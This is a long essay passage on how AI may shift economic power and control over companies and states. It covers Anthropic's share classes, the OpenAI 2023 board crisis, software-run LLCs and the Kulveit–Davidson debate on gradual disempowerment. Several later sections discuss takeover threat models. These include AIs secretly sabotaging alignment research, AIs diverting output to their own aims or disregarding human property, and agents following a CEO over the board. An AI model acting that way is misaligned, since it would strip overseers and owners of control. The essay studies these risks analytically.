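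The paper calls this market moderately concentrated, but American regulators lowered their cut-off in 2023 and now treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The four largest companies still had 81% of the market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, gives a much lower score of about 490 for model developers in 2025. That score is based on how many models each developer released, so a rarely used model counts as much as a popular one. The same paper gives cloud computing a score of 1,410, with three companies holding 63% of the market, and finds that models and cloud services are the least concentrated parts of the supply chain.

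Together these figures show a small group of very large companies that keep overtaking one another. High entry costs protect them from newcomers but not from one another. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. They suggest that AI companies can charge extra for a new ability only briefly, until competitors catch up.

High sales don't necessarily mean high profits either. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put revenue per employee in May 2026 at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any large listed technology company. But neither was making a profit. Revenue per employee is a better measure of how little labour these companies need for their size than of how much their owners earn.

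Companies that use AI can cut their costs without raising their profits. If every accountancy firm can rent the same AI, competition will force them to pass most of the savings on to clients. A firm keeps more of the gain if it has something its rivals can't rent, such as a well-known name, private data or a licence. Its AI supplier may also become a competitor, since a company that sells AI to law firms could sell legal advice directly.

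### What money can buy

Rudolf Laine, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, thinks the main advantage will go to the owners of capital. At present, results are surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and gave it more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. Laine thinks this is because outstanding people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most.

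AI that could replace such people would remove all three obstacles. Once one AI was known to be an outstanding engineer, anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies without having to find founders. Laine accepts that AI currently makes it easier to start a business, but expects this to reverse once AI no longer needs a human founder. People who started with little would lose their main way of overtaking the rich, and whoever held capital at that point would have a permanent advantage.

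Falling prices are a partial answer to Laine's argument. If the price of a given ability drops 13-fold a year, people with modest savings can soon afford it too. Whether that helps them depends on the work. A café only needs its accounts done competently, so cheap AI puts it level with a chain on that task. In a patent dispute or a race to develop a drug, the result depends on who has the better AI and more of it, and lower prices let both sides buy more without closing the gap.

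"Permanent" is also too strong. AI would protect the rich from competition by talented people without money, but the rich would still compete with one another. If ten funds can each copy the same brilliant engineer, none of them has an advantage in engineering, and some of their companies will fail. Governments can also tax or seize fortunes. Laine doubts that they will redistribute much, because large reductions in inequality have usually followed wars, revolutions, plagues or the collapse of states.

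### Companies, the corporate form and owners

The corporation as a legal form looks the safest. Someone who runs a business with AI agents and no staff still needs the legal protection a company provides. The Chinese newcomers that may take business from established companies are also companies.

Today's large companies are in a weaker position, and how weak depends on what makes them hard to copy. A railway is protected by its track, and a bank by its licence and depositors. A consultancy whose main asset is 50,000 clever analysts is much more vulnerable, even if it adopts AI early. It could also decline with little warning. In one version of the model by Imas and colleagues, human-only firms keep all their specialists while AI's coordination steadily improves, then all close at once when AI-only firms become slightly cheaper. Real markets are less uniform, but healthy sales this year are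 weak evidence that a company is safe.

Owners can move their capital out of a failing business, as Warren Buffett did. He took control of Berkshire Hathaway, a struggling American textile company, in 1965. For years it bought better looms, but its competitors bought them too, and customers got most of the benefit through lower prices. It closed its last mills in 1985, and the last of its textile jobs disappeared. By then Buffett had moved its money into insurance and other businesses. The same company later became one of the most valuable in the world, and its owners grew rich.

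If AI does replace most skilled work, people who own a broad range of assets will probably benefit more than any of today's companies. A founder whose whole fortune is in one AI lab faces much more risk. Most people own too little for this to help them, since the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine tenths of household-owned shares. A public fund should also diversify. Senator Sanders's plan covers only three AI companies, and a fund that also held land, power stations and shares in many other companies would lose less if a newcomer overtook all three.

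## Do shareholders still control a company that AI runs?

Anyone who owns shares in many companies, directly or through a public fund, has a claim on their profits and usually a vote at their meetings. Shareholders elect the board, the board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the managers and staff. AI is taking over work done by staff and some of the work done by managers. This is more worrying for shareholders because in most large companies they lack firm control over the board and chief executive.

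### What shareholders, directors, managers and staff can do

Shareholders can't simply tell managers what to do. In 1906 shareholders of an English company, the Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate, passed a resolution to sell the business by a majority of votes. The directors thought the sale was a bad idea and refused. The Court of Appeal backed them, because the company's rules left management to the board unless three quarters of the votes went against it. In Delaware, shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to the company's charter. They can also sue directors who enrich themselves at the company's expense, but courts rarely overrule honest business decisions, even bad ones.

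The board can dismiss the chief executive at any time. But outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they supervise. Staff have no right to direct the company, although it can't act without them. A government can overrule all of them, as Anthropic found when the June export-control order took Fable offline.

Shareholders lacked control of many large American companies long before AI. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means found that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them.

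Today the largest shareholders are often index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. The money belongs to savers, but the fund managers normally cast the votes. They have little reason to study any one company closely, since rival funds that own the same shares would benefit without doing the work.

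Index funds can still decide a contest for board seats that another shareholder starts. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, proposed its own candidates for the board. Three of them won seats, with votes from the big fund managers.

That couldn't happen at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the shares but has about 61% of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, as Meta does, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

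Unequal voting rights have not obviously hurt investors. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years of trading, while those with a single class of shares have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that unequal votes help, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them.

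### When OpenAI's staff overruled its board

OpenAI's investors had even less formal control in November 2023 than ordinary shareholders do. They had no vote for the non-profit's board, whose directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to profit. Four of the six directors were enough to dismiss Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal one minute beforehand, as Runciman remarked in a conversation with Lewis a few days later.

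According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, OpenAI's board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it, and the staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors brought him back.

The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft was credible because they had little to lose by leaving. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and ran them on its own computers. Staying without Altman might have cost the staff a lot of money, since they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was now in doubt. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the staff's letter. The board had every legal right to hold out, but the company would have had almost no staff left.

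The directors whose job was to put the mission before profit lost the dispute. The employees had their own money at stake, so they were not necessarily protecting the public. An independent review later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the directors. It found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal.

If AI had done the staff's work, nobody could have walked out, but Microsoft would still have had the computers and the licence. It might have restarted the work under Altman without hiring 700 people. To enforce the dismissal, the board would have needed control of the passwords to the company's systems and of the model's weights, the files of numbers that make it work. It would also have needed the AI agents to follow its orders over Altman's. The vote might have changed very little if Altman had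 set up those agents.

The directors would also have known less if AI had replaced OpenAI's staff. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. AI agents might report problems more reliably than employees who fear for their jobs, but only if somebody has set them up to report to the board. If the chief executive decides what they report, the directors lose their best source of information. Replacing the staff would therefore have weakened checks on both the board and Altman.

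### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and took about 26% of the shares. Microsoft got about 27%, and staff and other investors got the rest. OpenAI also removed its limits on how much investors could earn.

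The OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company but kept the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. The attorneys general also secured a safety committee at the Foundation that can stop a model's release.

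This is a lot of formal control for a charity, but when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The new structure also did not make OpenAI less dependent on its staff or its computer suppliers. Investors whose profits are uncapped also have more reason to fight a board that puts safety first.

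### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 under a structure that separates voting power from financial ownership much more thoroughly. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
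| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of a minority of directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

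The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that one seat was empty in October and that the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The Trust's power over the board has no end date. However, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They influence the company mainly by choosing directors.

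Before the sale, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust's own rules are not public. The company's charter at that time gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust, so any such power had to be in those unpublished rules. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the later filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together.

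The co-founders have far more votes than their equity would normally give them. Lichtenberg's figures imply that each of the seven owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, or roughly 10% together. In August, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company in total but still 50.1% of the general vote. Issuing more stock doesn't reduce their percentage of the vote either.

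The founders lose their special share if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. So public investors can decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked or too few of them remain. Anthropic warned buyers that they otherwise "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

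Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees shares with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. This formal control is small, but unlike the leverage that OpenAI's staff used in 2023, it wouldn't disappear just because AI did the employees' jobs. However, only employees hold these shares, so if AI replaced most of the staff, the few whom managers kept would cast all the employee votes.

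Nobody has tested this structure in a crisis. A board majority appointed by the Trust could dismiss Amodei, much as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but the founders, the staff and the companies that supply Anthropic's computers might not accept the decision.

### A delay that shareholders didn't vote on

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion. Eleven days later, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

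*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it if its rivals kept going.

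This is evidence that managers can choose caution over speed at a company with public shareholders. It also shows that they can do so without telling those shareholders much beforehand. Mowshowitz had read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators in, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless its AI could help build better AI. Five weeks later, Anthropic's managers slowed down anyway, without a shareholder vote.

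The cost to investors is harder to judge. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter, and it can keep selling its existing models during a training delay. Investors lose what the next model would have earned in the extra weeks, plus the revenue from any customers who leave for a rival.

Shareholders may also gain from the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices attract good recruits, and that competitors then copy those practices. If that is right, the delay could be good business, so it doesn't show what Anthropic's managers would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted.

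The legal form of an ordinary for-profit corporation helps its shareholders. In a 2010 Delaware case, eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified advertising site Craigslist, challenged a takeover defence that the site's founders had adopted to protect its public-service culture. The court struck down the defence and held that directors of an ordinary for-profit corporation can't openly refuse to maximise its value for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation have much more room, because they must by law consider other people's interests as well.

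Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already argued in September that society shouldn't entrust the pace of AI to Amodei, whose company was winning the race. The training delay doesn't resolve this objection, because Anthropic's managers decided to wait until January and can decide not to wait next time. Investors have equally little say in that decision whether they want more caution or more speed.

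### Companies with no human owners

Since the *Salomon* ruling it has been clear that a company is legally separate from its shareholders. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, went further and asked whether a company could have no owners at all. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) describes how someone might create one with a limited liability company, or LLC. This is an American kind of company whose owners, known as members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. The method has four steps:

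1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The LLC receives the software and anything else it needs, such as money.
4. The person resigns, and the LLC has no members left.

If the law lets the LLC continue, the software now directs a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue, without any court or parliament having to recognize the software itself as a person.

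Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would be especially useful to criminals and terrorists. Nobody can put software in prison, and in much of the United States a company can hide who controls it. LoPucki doubted that governments would stop these companies, because American states and small countries compete to register companies. A company banned in one place could move its registration to another.

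Lawyers have disputed whether Bayern's method works. Many state laws say that an LLC must dissolve if it has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thinks an operating agreement can override this rule in some states, and that elsewhere two LLCs could own each other. Matthew Scherer rejects this reading of the law in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). A judge could also decide that legislators who allowed flexible operating agreements never meant to allow companies without people. The practical obstacles may matter more. American banks normally have to identify a person who controls a company before they open its account, though software might be able to use cryptocurrency instead.

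LoPucki wanted companies to disclose who controls them. A US law that took effect in 2024 moved in that direction by requiring most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have instead passed laws against AI personhood, in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively. Utah's law bars public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. These laws do not seem to block Bayern's route, because there the legal person is the LLC and the software only gives it instructions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to blocking it, since it would also stop AI from owning property or serving as a director or manager.

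Even Ohio's bill wouldn't prevent the simplest way of letting AI run a company, which is to keep a human owner and a human director who sign whatever the AI gives them. This breaks no rule about members and doesn't need a clever reading of the law. It is probably a more common danger than the memberless LLC, because it can happen gradually in companies whose owners never planned it.

### What Danish foundations show

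Foundations have long controlled large Danish companies such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. A Danish foundation has no owners or members, so no person ultimately controls these companies through ownership. The foundation's own board runs it according to its charter, and a public authority supervises the board.

Steen Thomsen and colleagues, in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Some of this may reflect which companies get foundations, since a founder is more likely to donate a solid business than a failing one. Still, the Danish record gives little support to the claim that a company needs ordinary shareholders to be well run.

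A foundation can also be a forceful owner. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs and its share price had fallen sharply, the foundation demanded faster change on the board. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over.

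That intervention worked because people at the foundation could see that the company was in trouble, had the votes to act and had a reason to care about the result. Novo Nordisk's profits fund the foundation. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, which should make it easier for them to put safety first but gives them less reason to notice ordinary bad management. Both arrangements rely on people paying attention, whereas an LLC controlled by software would have no owner, no such board and no supervisor who knew the company's purpose.

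### Whether a company can turn against its shareholders

People who worry less about AI-run companies often argue that a company can't turn against its shareholders, because it exists to make money for them. This is roughly true of large companies today. Most people who own index funds know almost nothing about the companies in them and have done well anyway.

AI could even strengthen the shareholders' position. An AI manager that reliably pursued the owners' interests would remove much of what Jensen and Meckling called agency costs, since it wouldn't raise its own pay or expand the company at the owners' expense. Profits are also fairly easy to measure, so investors would notice if an AI-run company stopped making them.

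But shareholders can safely remain ignorant only because other people watch the company. Analysts study the accounts, auditors check them, and buyers look for badly run companies to take over. Even these checks can fail. Enron had voting shareholders, a famous auditor and plenty of analysts, and its shareholders still lost nearly everything. If AI agents negotiate a company's contracts, keep its books and write the papers for its board, the directors would still have formal control, but they may approve decisions they can't really assess and not know when to intervene.

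Shareholders can use AI to monitor a company that AI runs. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business announced that it would stop using outside advisers on how to vote its American shares and rely on an AI tool of its own. Such tools could help a lot, since software can read every document from thousands of companies, which a small team of people can't do. They would help less if the investor's tool and the company's AI managers were versions of the same model and shared its mistakes.

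A public shareholder in Meta or Anthropic could work out exactly what was wrong with the company and still not have enough votes to change it. The remaining protection is to sell the shares, which works only for those who sell before everyone else finds out.

Shareholders also have interests that a company can damage while raising the value of their shares. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and has $50,000 in an index fund. Companies replace their staff with AI, the worker loses the job, and the fund rises by half. The worker gains $25,000 as a shareholder but loses $60,000 in wages in the first year alone. The worker would need $1.5 million in shares to replace that wage with a 4% annual return.

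The claim holds best for rich, diversified owners of companies whose shares carry equal votes and whose accounts are honest, as long as the AI does what the board intends. Directors could make it hold more often by hiring their own technical staff and auditors, with direct access to the company's systems and the authority to stop its agents. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company on safety, and Amodei wants them to have access like employees have. A board that depends on AI to run its business needs evaluators with similar access to check the rest of the company's operations.

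## Could states and corporations carry on with no human in control?

Good evaluators could help directors keep control of one AI-run company. But its competitors would be using AI too, and some writers think directors, owners and ministers could all eventually lose control because of competition. States and corporations can already outlast their people and sometimes overrule them. They might also be able to run with nobody in charge.

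A state or corporation could carry on with no human in control even if people still held every office and every share. This could happen if AI made the decisions and those people were unable to change the institution's course.

### Why organisations may gain more from AI than people do

Jan Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* that AI suits organisations better than it suits individuals. A human brain is good at running one person but much worse at running a company, which has to spread its thinking over many brains and loses information between them. Suppose a warning about a faulty product passes through five managers, and each passes on 90% of what matters. The chief executive receives about 59% of it, whereas AI staff could pass on the whole file.

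Kulveit bets that it would be easier to "upload" Google than a person. A company already consists largely of roles, records and procedures, and AI can take over the roles one at a time. Nobody knows how to move a human mind onto a computer, and a person with an AI assistant still has the same brain and the same 24 hours in a day.

Kulveit imagines that people have 60% of the world's agency, meaning its capacity to pursue goals, while corporations and states have 20% each. If AI makes people twice as effective and organisations six times as effective, people's total rises from 60 to 120, while the organisations' combined total rises from 40 to 240. People can then do more than before, but they have less influence over what happens because their share has fallen from 60% to a third.

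This is why Kulveit expects that giving everyone a personal AI would help only slightly. Even if corporations and states could use only the same models as everyone else, a company's AIs would share information and work towards the same aims, while a million people's AIs would each represent a different person's wishes.

How much this matters depends on whether people want the same thing. If a bank overcharges 10,000 customers by $30 each, few of them will sue today. Their AIs could combine the complaints into one $300,000 claim at almost no cost. A reader of Kulveit's post similarly argued that AIs with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. But when a town has to decide where to put a data centre, its residents disagree, so their AIs would pursue conflicting aims while the developer's AI pursues only one.

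Another reader proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI, and that these AIs all debate in a parliament with fixed rules. In a free market, this reader thought, the rich would buy more and smarter AIs, and reckless people would get ahead by supervising theirs less. So the government would have to ban more powerful private AIs. That requires a state strong enough to enforce equality and willing to accept limits on its own AI. Kulveit's preferred remedy, a state devoted to empowering its citizens, has the same difficulty.

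The reader who was hopeful about coordination also thought people might live well without power, as pets often do, if the AIs that companies and states built truly cared about them. That life might be comfortable, but it would depend entirely on the AIs continuing to care.

Organisations don't yet have the advantage that Kulveit describes. In the tests that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of AI agents often lost information when handing over work, a problem AI is supposed to solve. But a company can improve how its agents work together more easily than it can improve its managers' mental abilities.

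### Whether owners and rulers would lose control too

Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary people have less hold on the state when it no longer depends on them for taxes and soldiers. They argue that leaders and owners could lose control as well. Companies and governments adopt AI to keep up with competitors, and those that waited for people to check its decisions would fall behind. Eventually leaders and owners would approve whatever the AI recommended, even when the results were bad for them.

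Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts much of this argument but rejects its conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI is aligned, a few people will gain most of the power and keep it.

His economic argument is that somebody will own the machines. Suppose a country has an income of 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. If AI does all the work for no pay, the whole 100 goes to the owners, who are people. Most people could still end up with very little. If the country's capital were as unequally owned as American shares are today, the richest tenth of households would get nearly 90.

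AIs might earn wages instead. Davidson expects competition among cheaply copied AIs to push their pay down towards the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them little to save. If they earned more, governments could tax those earnings at over 50% and give the money to people.

Davidson makes a similar argument about the state. Its leaders would stay in office and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would all fail to avoid a disaster their advisers had predicted. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

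Kulveit replied that holding an office doesn't guarantee having its power. Britain's tax agency, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. Kings then had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. The present king has almost no say, though the agency still collects taxes in his name.

Another reader objected that kings lost their power through force or the threat of it, rather than quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, James II lost his throne in 1688, and later monarchs gave way knowing what might happen if they refused. The objection is largely right. The British monarchy does show that a title can last for centuries after its power has gone. But that power went to other people who wanted it and were prepared to fight for it, so the example is poor evidence that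 everyone could quietly lose power.

Kulveit makes a better argument by asking whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the American state as an institution, officials might end up signing whatever it produced. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and other officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't notice the problem and change the AI's goals.

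A government could also take a middle course and train its AI to accept orders only from the office with legal authority over each matter, so that a court could overrule a minister and Congress could overrule the president. This would keep people in control as long as they understood enough to know when to give a different order. Cotra's proposal for AI that obeys the law is similar.

The two sides also disagree about whether wealth protects people from bad ideas. Davidson expects people with money to pay for culture that is good for them, and others to copy people who are visibly flourishing. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want. He claims anonymous social media accounts run by people with hardly any money influence what Elon Musk thinks, though Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson points out that people would own the AIs that produce culture. That helps only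 if the owners care about more than clicks, and David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, notes that people already produce clickbait for money.

Duvenaud also questioned whether most people could live on their investments. If someone steals a worker's savings, the worker can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. If there were no wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position and would depend on the state to protect their property.

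He added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic's shares, but the public sale valued the company at more than a trillion dollars, so earlier investors had already made enormous gains. But another commenter noted that rules that keep most people out of good investments also keep AIs out. The rules therefore do little to explain why humans would lose their wealth, though they help explain why it might concentrate among a few people.

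### Alignment, competition and coordination

Much of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks people could lose control even if AI does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything outrageous. Davidson is much less worried about AI that meets this standard. Such an AI can still leave its developer worse off in the long run if the developer cares more about next quarter's profits than about keeping control.

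Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could set millions of AIs to work on the problem, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human researcher. If these AIs were reasonably trustworthy, they would make their successors more trustworthy. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover rather than a gradual loss of control. This argument is plausible for faults that a test can detect. It is less convincing for an AI that gives its owner bad advice about the next twenty years, because nobody can check that advice until many of those years have passed.

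Whether anyone can afford to use safer AI depends on how strong the competition is. David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, expects safer AI to perform considerably worse. A company with a 5% profit margin can't pay 10% more to run its business on trustworthy AI unless its competitors do the same or its customers will pay extra. So people might know how to build aligned AI and still use something else. Krueger also thinks some leaders would accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a century and let their AI take over afterwards.

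Davidson tried to build the best case for his opponents and found it more convincing than he had expected. His scenario has about 20 frontier AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for customers. Most people prefer an AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering truthful AIs because the warnings these give are embarrassing. Competing requires AIs that use more than 99% of what they produce for worthless aims of their own and pass on the rest. The few people who object own too little to change anything. Davidson still thinks change on this scale is unlikely.

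Coordination is easier with fewer parties. Four leaders form six pairs who have to trust each other, while 20 companies form 190. Davidson's main argument assumes that power has already concentrated in a small group that meets repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect retaliation. But he also describes how even a small group might fail to coordinate. One country's AI has to inspect the code and training data of another's before it can trust it, and the other country won't allow that because the inspecting AI might steal its secrets. Krueger adds that rivals who would all gain from a deal can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

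The record so far doesn't clearly favour either side. States mostly respected a norm against conquest for decades after 1945, which is much harder to agree on than a technical standard. In AI, six American companies made only an unenforceable promise at the White House, and Anthropic delayed its next model on its own. But these companies could all still expect to stay in business, and Davidson thinks people would try much harder once the danger was obvious. He also thinks it makes sense to leave much of the work until then, because better AI could help. By that time, though, workers and voters may have much less leverage.

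Davidson seems right that rule by a small group is the likelier first result. For most people, that would feel much like rule by nobody, since they would have lost their influence either way. But they could probably do more about a small group of owners, who may quarrel among themselves, give in to pressure or leave their fortunes to kinder heirs. If every leader is only responding to competition, persuading or replacing one of them changes very little.

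### How long an AI-run institution could last

An organisation that no longer needed people might also stop changing in the ways people do. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

Hobbes's state needed a rule of succession because rulers die. The people who run human institutions also forget what the founders meant, or appoint successors who want something else. An institution run by AIs could store its goals digitally, correct copying errors and keep copies in many places. It could also guard against its AIs gradually acquiring different goals. Whenever a difficult question came up, it could restart an original version of the AI, tell it only what it needed to know and ask what it would do.

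The institution could also have several AIs vote. If each of five copies has a 10% chance of misjudging a question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. With eleven copies, the figure falls to about 0.03%. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that all the copies share, such as the false beliefs that spread among OpenAI's agents during the Hugging Face attack. Finnveden and colleagues therefore claim only that voting removes random drift. For other kinds of drift, they suggest testing the AIs in simulations, reading their thoughts with better tools, and keeping them away from questions that might change their goals, which at the extreme would require the institution to stop all progress in philosophy.

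To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution's risk of ending would have to average about one in 1.4 million a year. For states between 1816 and 1945, that risk was about one in 200 a year.

Finnveden and colleagues make some large assumptions to get from one figure to the other. They assume that AI can do everything people do, at least as well and as cheaply, and that someone has solved alignment. They also assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a rival from forming. They argue that this is feasible, but say little about whether anyone would want to do it.

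The argument relies heavily on the assumption of dominance. States have mostly ended because other states conquered them or they fell apart, and many listed companies disappeared because another company bought them. Perfect memory wouldn't have saved Poland from its neighbours in the eighteenth century. So the argument gives little reason to think that an AI-run OpenAI or Denmark would last for a very long time in a world full of rivals.

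If the assumptions did hold, the founders' choices would matter a great deal, because later generations might have no way to correct them. The founders could require the institution to make every major decision democratically, and it might protect that rule better than any constitution has. They could also build in their own religion or their own right to rule.

### Whether AIs would respect human property

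Davidson's owners keep their power only if the law continues to recognise what they own. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that the law could continue to do so. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who are law-abiding enough to respect their property, whether or not those neighbours share their values.

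As a safeguard, Hanson recommends in *Chalmers Reply #2* that AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same institutions, or similar ones, that keep the peace between AIs and people. Because AIs would need courts and contracts for their own business, they couldn't easily damage people's rights without damaging their own.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs that owned property would have a reason to leave people's property alone. Alaska's wealth, leaving out federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take everything and easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards, and people would stop investing. AIs that owned property would, on this argument, have the same reason to hold back.

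Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book on the subject. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief, because other people don't think hens own eggs. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. They might not need a reputation for honesty if they could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a new AI to enforce their agreements. People couldn't join such agreements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

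Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running across a board. They predict that the human residents would soon hold the real power despite those laws. The comparison is unfair to people in some ways, since people, unlike mice, can read a contract or hire a lawyer. But these abilities would help them only if someone had a reason to listen to their complaints.

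American history supports their objection better than the examples of hens and mice do. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States, yet in 1832 Georgia gave away their land in a lottery, and the winners received legal title to it. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees harmed the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its promises. That may be true, but settlers still trusted their own property deeds, so a society can keep property secure for its members while taking it from outsiders.

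Assadi accepts that the argument fails in three situations: one AI dominates all the others, AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property law, or they settle on a rule that only AIs can own things. A slow takeoff makes all three less likely, because AIs would spend years working inside human companies and relying on human courts. Assadi put the chance of an explosion in AI capabilities from software improvements alone at 5% to 10%. By November 2026 even Ege Erdil, whose forecast was relatively cautious, gave a higher chance than that of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

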